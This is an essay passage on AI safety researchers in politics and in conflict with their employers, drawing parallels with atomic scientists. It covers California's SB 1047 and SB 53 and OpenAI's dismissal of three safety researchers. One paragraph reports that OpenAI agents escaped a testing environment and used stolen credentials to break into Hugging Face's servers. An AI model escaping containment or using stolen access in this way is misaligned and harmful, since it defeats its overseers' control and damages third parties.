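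Researchers helped start the bill and argued for it. One of its sponsors was the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit run by computer scientist Dan Hendrycks. Hinton, Bengio, Russell and law professor Lawrence Lessig called it the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign it, although OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After obtaining amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

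Equally eminent researchers opposed the bill. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, whose image collection helped start the modern AI boom, warned that the bill would harm university research and discourage companies from releasing models openly. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Andrew Ng, who founded Google's main AI research team, thought lawmakers should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

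Both sides questioned their opponents' financial interests. Critics pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded a company that might sell safety testing, and he gave up his shares. Li had founded a company with money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against the bill.

The legislature passed SB 1047, but Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it applied strict rules to the largest models even when people used them for harmless tasks, and ignored smaller models that might be just as dangerous. He then asked Li and two other academics to advise him on a better approach. In June 2025 their group recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, report serious incidents and protect employees who raise concerns.

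Wiener put much of this into a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Large developers must now publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. They face fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The new bill dropped the requirements for outside audits and a way to shut models down, as well as the special liability for catastrophes.

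The sequence resembles 1945-46, when scientists helped to defeat one atomic energy bill and Congress passed another. But this time the researchers who wanted restraint had to get a bill through two chambers and avoid a governor's veto, while their opponents had the easier task of stopping it.

Newsom would have had little reason to appoint Li's group without the campaign for SB 1047, so that bill's supporters deserve some credit for SB 53. SB 53 requires much less of the companies than those supporters had wanted. Anthropic endorsed it, and most leading developers had already promised to publish safety plans, so the law's main effect may be to stop them from quietly abandoning those plans.

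Congress could still override the state AI laws that researchers argued for, whereas no higher legislature could override the Atomic Energy Act. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Ryan Baasch, an official at the National Economic Council, has worked to have federal law override state AI laws. If he succeeds, the researchers will have to win the same argument again in Washington, where the companies are better organised than anyone the Federation of Atomic Scientists faced in 1945.

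### The dismissals at OpenAI

Some researchers have decided they can do more from outside the AI companies. In September 2026, Joe Benton left Anthropic and Josh Engels left Google DeepMind for independent safety research, according to International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026). Unlike Rotblat, who could not publicly explain why he left Los Alamos, they were free to say that increasingly capable systems worried them.

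Others stayed and came into conflict with their employer. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. In early October news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni.

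OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called this a breach of trust and denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. It did not say what the information was.

The three researchers disputed this in an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, which he considered part of his job. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on ways to keep AI systems monitorable. The researchers said he was careful to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. The three feared the dismissals had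 already made their former colleagues less willing to disagree, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside monitors in.

Nobody outside the dispute can yet say who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule on confidential material while trying to help an investigator, and OpenAI may have enforced the rule strictly because it disliked what they were doing. Oppenheimer's judges likewise had a real lie to hold against him, but his advice had also made him enemies.

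Losing a job at OpenAI is in most ways a lighter punishment than losing a security clearance. Korbak, Wang and Balesni lost access to one company's models and could criticise OpenAI in public within days, whereas Oppenheimer lost access to all the government's nuclear secrets.

But a company can act with much less explanation than a government. Oppenheimer's hearing was unfair, but it produced a published transcript that historians could examine and a decision that a later energy secretary could vacate. OpenAI has published neither its evidence nor its findings, and no outside body has to review them.

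The professors who contradicted the Pentagon over missile defence also had better protection than the OpenAI researchers, who depended on the company they were criticising for both their salaries and their information.

SB 53 gives employees in this position some protection, but it may not cover their case. It bars large developers from punishing safety staff for reporting a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with the authority to deal with it. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, even those the company has invited in.
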